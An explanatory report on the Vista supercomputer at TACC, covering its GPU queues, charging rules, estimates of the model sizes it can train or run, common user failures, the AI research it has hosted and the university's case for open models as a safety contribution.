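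CGAI has since acquired GPUs of its own. The first were 72 Blackwells, which the university announced in January 2025 and housed at TACC. They may be in the rack that TACC attached to Vista a year later. In November 2025 the university said it would dedicate more than 1,000 GPUs to CGAI for its own faculty and student researchers, especially those who need hundreds at a time. The Texas Legislature had appropriated $20 million towards the university's new AI hardware.

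It is unclear how many of those 1,000 GPUs were new. UT Austin News' *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* reported that the additional GPUs would "nearly double" the centre's capacity. By the university's count, CGAI already had Vista's 600 GPUs and the 72 Blackwells, so another 1,000 would have multiplied its total by about two and a half. The numbers fit better if the 1,000 included Vista and the purchase added around 500. In that case, the university was still counting all of Vista as reserved for its own researchers, even though TACC also offers it to NAIRR projects.

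The new GPUs have probably moved some of the largest University of Texas projects off Vista, but no published figures confirm this. TACC's total of 697,000 jobs is not broken down by date or type of user. CGAI's call for proposals still offers time on Vista.

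## What AI work Vista can carry

Vista runs work in batches. A user logs in, writes a script stating how many nodes a program needs and for how long, and submits it to Slurm, the software that schedules jobs. The job then waits in one of three queues. The June 2026 version of TACC's user guide lists the queue limits, which TACC may change without notice.

| Queue | Node type | Most nodes per job | Longest job | Most nodes per user | SUs per node-hour |
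|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gh | GH | 64 | 48 hours | 192 | 1 |
| gh-dev | GH | 8 | 2 hours | 8 | 1 |
| gg | GG | 32 | 48 hours | 128 | 0.33 |

The gh-dev queue is for testing, and each user can run only one job there at a time.

TACC charges for the time a job actually runs, so a job that reserves 48 hours and finishes in 10 is charged for 10 hours per node. The minimum charge is 15 minutes per job. A five-minute job on four GH nodes is therefore charged 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1 SU, although the user guide misprints the answer to this example as 0.5. Because of the minimum, a thousand one-minute tests use 250 SUs as separate jobs but about 17 SUs in a single job.

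Users cannot extend a job after submitting it. A program that needs more than 48 hours must periodically save its state to disk (checkpointing) so that a follow-up job can resume from the last save. Slurm can start the follow-up automatically, but the option in TACC's guide works only if the earlier job finishes successfully. A job that hits the time limit does not count as successful, so the program should save and exit shortly before the limit.

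### How large a model Vista can train

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. It is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter.

The estimates below also assume that each GPU sustains 40 percent of its 16-bit peak of 990 teraflops, or 396 teraflops. This rate is about two-thirds of the best speed that Khalilov and colleagues measured for plain matrix multiplication on the same chip, so well-tuned software could plausibly reach it. Anyone who uses the user guide's figure of 1,979 teraflops instead of 990 will expect training to run twice as fast and may request half the time they need.

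The largest single job uses 64 GPUs for 48 hours, or 3,072 GPU-hours, and performs about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 120N² FLOP, so this is enough to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens.

| Computing time | GPU-hours | FLOP | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAI exploratory grant | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.4 billion |
| Largest single job | 3,072 | 4.4 × 10^21 | 6 billion |
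| CGAI standard grant | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 7.7 billion |
| The 25,000-SU example in the NAIRR training slides | 25,000 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 17 billion |
| All 600 GPUs for 30 days | 432,000 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 72 billion |

Five times the computing time allows for a model only a little more than twice as large. Developers also often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because this improves a model without increasing the computation needed to run it. With a trillion tokens, the largest single job could train a model of only about 0.7 billion parameters.

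The table also assumes that the first attempt works. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a study of training language models with 8-bit arithmetic, gives a more realistic budget. Its experiments ran on another machine with Grace Hopper chips, typically using 64 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter models. The main experiments took 13,443 GPU-hours, including 886 on runs in which training broke down. This total excludes preliminary experiments. On Vista, the main experiments alone would use more than two and a half standard CGAI grants.

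Vista is far too small to train commercial models. Anthropic's chief science officer says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. All 600 of Vista's GPUs would need about 13 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the main training. A tenth of 10^26 FLOP would still occupy all of Vista for 16 months. A reply to the post points out that, because the claim covers only "most" of the models, Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10^26.

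### What one GPU per node costs

Each GH node has one GPU, so a job that uses several GPUs has to send data between them over the network, at 50 GB a second per node. How much this slows training depends on how a team divides the work.

In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the whole model and processes different text. In each step, the GPUs average their gradients, the proposed corrections to the parameters. For a 6-billion-parameter model, 16-bit gradients take up 12 GB. With the usual averaging method, each GPU sends about twice that, which takes half a second. If 64 GPUs process 2 million tokens per step, the arithmetic takes about 2.8 seconds, and the GPUs can do most of the sending during that time.

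Memory sets an earlier limit, because standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the running averages that guide the corrections. A model with 6 billion parameters would need 96 GB, which would fill the GPU's HBM and leave no room for intermediate results. Sharded training avoids this by dividing those 96 GB among the GPUs, 1.5 GB each. Each GPU then fetches a layer's weights just before using them. This raises the traffic to about 36 GB per GPU per step, which takes about 0.7 seconds, but much of the transfer can still overlap with the arithmetic.

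Another method splits each layer of the model between GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results several times per layer. If the 64 GPUs worked in pairs, each would send about 65 GB per step, which takes 1.3 seconds. The GPUs would spend most of that time waiting, because the next calculation needs the combined result, so each step could take almost 50% longer. Data-parallel and sharded training therefore suit Vista much better.

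DeltaAI, the Illinois machine that is second to Vista in Hopper GPUs among the NAIRR systems, is better for splitting layers across GPUs. ACCESS, an NSF programme that gives researchers time on academic computers, describes it as 114 nodes, each with four Grace Hopper superchips connected by NVLink. A team can spread a layer over four GPUs with a combined 384 GB of HBM and keep all the traffic inside the node. JUPITER's four-GPU nodes have the same advantage. Jobs that need only one GPU are at no disadvantage on Vista, and they get the node's 72 CPU cores and network connection to themselves.

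### Running existing models

Many researchers download a large model instead of training one, then study its answers or its internal workings. Running a trained model, called inference, is limited mainly by memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, so it does not fit in the GPU's 96 GB of memory.

One solution is to round the weights to 8 bits, which shrinks the model to 70 GB. The rounding may change some answers slightly, which matters when measuring small differences in behaviour. Another solution is to leave part of the model in the CPU's memory, an ability TACC advertised at Vista's launch as a way "to enable bigger AI models." This works, but it is slow because the GPU has to read all the weights, including those in the slower CPU memory, for every token it generates. A third is to reserve two nodes and put half of the layers on each. Little data has to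 pass between the nodes, but TACC charges for both, and with a single request only one GPU works at a time.

The table gives the upper limits set by memory speed when a model answers one request at a time. The second row assumes 80 GB of weights in HBM and 60 GB in CPU memory.

| Set-up for 70 billion parameters | Tokens per second | SUs per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, one node | 57 | 5 |
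| 16 bits, one node, partly in CPU memory | 6.5 | 43 |
| 16 bits, two nodes | 29 | 19 |

Real speeds per request will be lower, but inference software can process many requests together and read the weights once for all of them, which considerably reduces the GPU time per token. A researcher who wants a model to answer 10,000 test questions will therefore finish sooner by sending them in large groups.

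A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 11 GH nodes, even at 8 bits per parameter. The 48-hour limit makes Vista unsuitable for a public chatbot or any other service that has to stay online.

Vista can easily handle fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. Adjusting all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 3.4 GPU-hours by the formula above. The job needs the memory of at least two nodes. A standard CGAI grant would cover well over a thousand such runs.

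### Common failures

Software is the most likely obstacle for a new user. Many Python packages come already compiled, and some have no Arm version, so the user has to compile those or do without them. Containers, which bundle a program with its software environment, also fail if they were built for x86. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, does have an Arm version, and TACC explains how to install it. TACC warns that NVIDIA's mathematical libraries for Grace have not been fully tested with other software, and it is still working out how to use them with its own Python, R and MATLAB installations.

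In the guide's recipe for Accelerate, a library for training on several GPUs, the command for activating the Python environment is missing the end of the file path and will fail as printed. The guide also suggests keeping a Python environment in scratch storage, despite the ten-day deletion rule there, so a user who returns after two weeks away could find some of the environment's files missing. Reading a file on a login node does not reset the ten days, and TACC forbids changing the access dates artificially.

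The deletion policy also affects research on models' internal activations. A typical model of 8 billion parameters has 32 layers, each producing about 4,000 numbers per token. Saving all of them for 100 million tokens would take 26 terabytes, but a user's permanent space holds only one terabyte. Researchers therefore have to analyse the data before it is deleted, save only a sample, or copy the files to another system.

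TACC charges for the whole node even if the GPU does nothing, so downloading data and preparing text are better done on the GG nodes, which have a lower charge rate. A small model may also leave most of the GPU idle, so users can run several programs on one GPU. When TACC tested this with two copies of Amber, a molecular simulation program, the total gain was 1.2-fold, and it expects a larger gain from programs that use less of the GPU. AI agents can also waste an allocation. In May 2026 TACC reminded users that they are responsible for anything an AI tool starts on their behalf, and that it will charge the tool's computing time to their project.

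### Queues and waiting times

Slurm gives somewhat higher priority to jobs from people who have not used the machine recently, and it sometimes keeps nodes empty until enough are free for a large job, so jobs don't always run in the order they arrive. In the guide's sample printout, all but four of the 576 nodes in the main GPU queue are busy, so a 64-node job would have to wait for others to finish. A long training run has to wait in the queue again for each of its 48-hour parts, unless the team submits them early enough.

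Waiting time is the most common complaint across TACC's systems, according to Stanzione's 2026 slides, and the 48-hour limit on jobs is among the top five. Users submit 477 jobs an hour to the four largest machines. To start every job immediately, TACC would have to run 23,000 at once, which he estimates would take 80,000 servers and $2 billion of hardware. His estimate assumes that every job runs for the full 48 hours. Many finish much sooner, so the cost would be lower, though still far beyond TACC's budget. He gives no waiting times for Vista.

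His figure of 697,000 jobs on Vista probably includes many failed and cancelled ones. Slurm numbers jobs consecutively, and the numbers in the user guide's sample listing reach 697,802, so he may have used the latest job number as the total. Most of Vista's jobs must be small, because even if all of its nodes had been busy from the start, the average job would have used fewer than 20 node-hours, compared with 3,072 for the largest job allowed.

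### What AI researchers have used it for

Several job names in the sample listing refer to language-model research, such as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. These jobs use one node each. The largest GPU job on the list is for 16 nodes and is named after a protein.

Published papers show a similar range. *Walk fast but be careful* is about what happens when masked diffusion models, which generate data by filling in blanks, fill in several blanks at once. The team did all its training and testing on Vista. Training each model on 100,000 examples took about half an hour on one GPU, and most tests took between ten minutes and two hours. A project like this needs only a small part of an exploratory grant.

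*OpenThoughts* (2025) was a much larger effort to find good training data for reasoning models and publish the recipes. Its team thanks CGAI and TACC for time on Vista, along with several computing centres in Germany and the LEONARDO supercomputer in Italy. The paper does not specify which experiments ran where, so Vista's share of the work is unknown.

*ChartMuseum* (2025) tests how well AI models reason about charts. It also credits Vista through CGAI, and its funders included the foundation Open Philanthropy and the university's responsible AI programme, Good Systems. It is the closest of the three papers to AI safety, because that field includes evaluating what models can do, but it does not cover dangerous capabilities or whether models follow human intentions.

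No well-known alignment or interpretability paper credits Vista. Some may exist unnoticed, because researchers usually mention computing time only in their acknowledgements, which are hard to search. The NAIRR pilot's early emphasis on safety has not made Vista a visible centre for such work.

### Open models and the gap in scale

The university presents its AI computing partly as a contribution to safety. When CGAI launched in 2024, its director, Alex Dimakis, said in Levy's announcement that open models, open data and peer-reviewed research were "the safest way to drive the upcoming AI revolution." In 2025, UT Austin News described CGAI's cluster as one of the few places that can train large models and release them publicly, which it considered critical to making their output "trustworthy and interpretable."

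Outside researchers need a model's weights to examine its internal workings, and they also need its training data to trace a behaviour back to its origin. Companies rarely release both, but a university can. It can also share copies saved throughout training, so that others can study when a behaviour first appears. But anyone who downloads an open model can also train it to drop its safeguards, so whether openness makes a model safer depends on what the model can do.

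The difference in scale weakens the university's case further. Adam Klivans, a member of CGAI's scientific board, said in 2024 that his team had trained "extremely large neural networks" on Vista. They may have been large for a university, but a model from Vista's largest single job is trained with less than a twenty-thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. Some behaviours appear only in more capable models, and researchers cannot learn how those arise by studying a 6-billion-parameter model, even a fully documented one. Vista is more useful for developing inspection methods on small models and then trying them on larger ones that companies have released.

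Vista is cheap for that purpose. If it cost about $24 million, as Ruhela's account of its funding suggests, and runs for five years, the hardware costs about 90 cents per GPU-hour, excluding electricity and staff. At that rate, a standard CGAI grant uses roughly $4,600 worth of hardware. Stanzione estimates that replacing all of TACC's systems with commercial cloud services would cost the university $400 million to $500 million a year, but he doesn't show the calculation.
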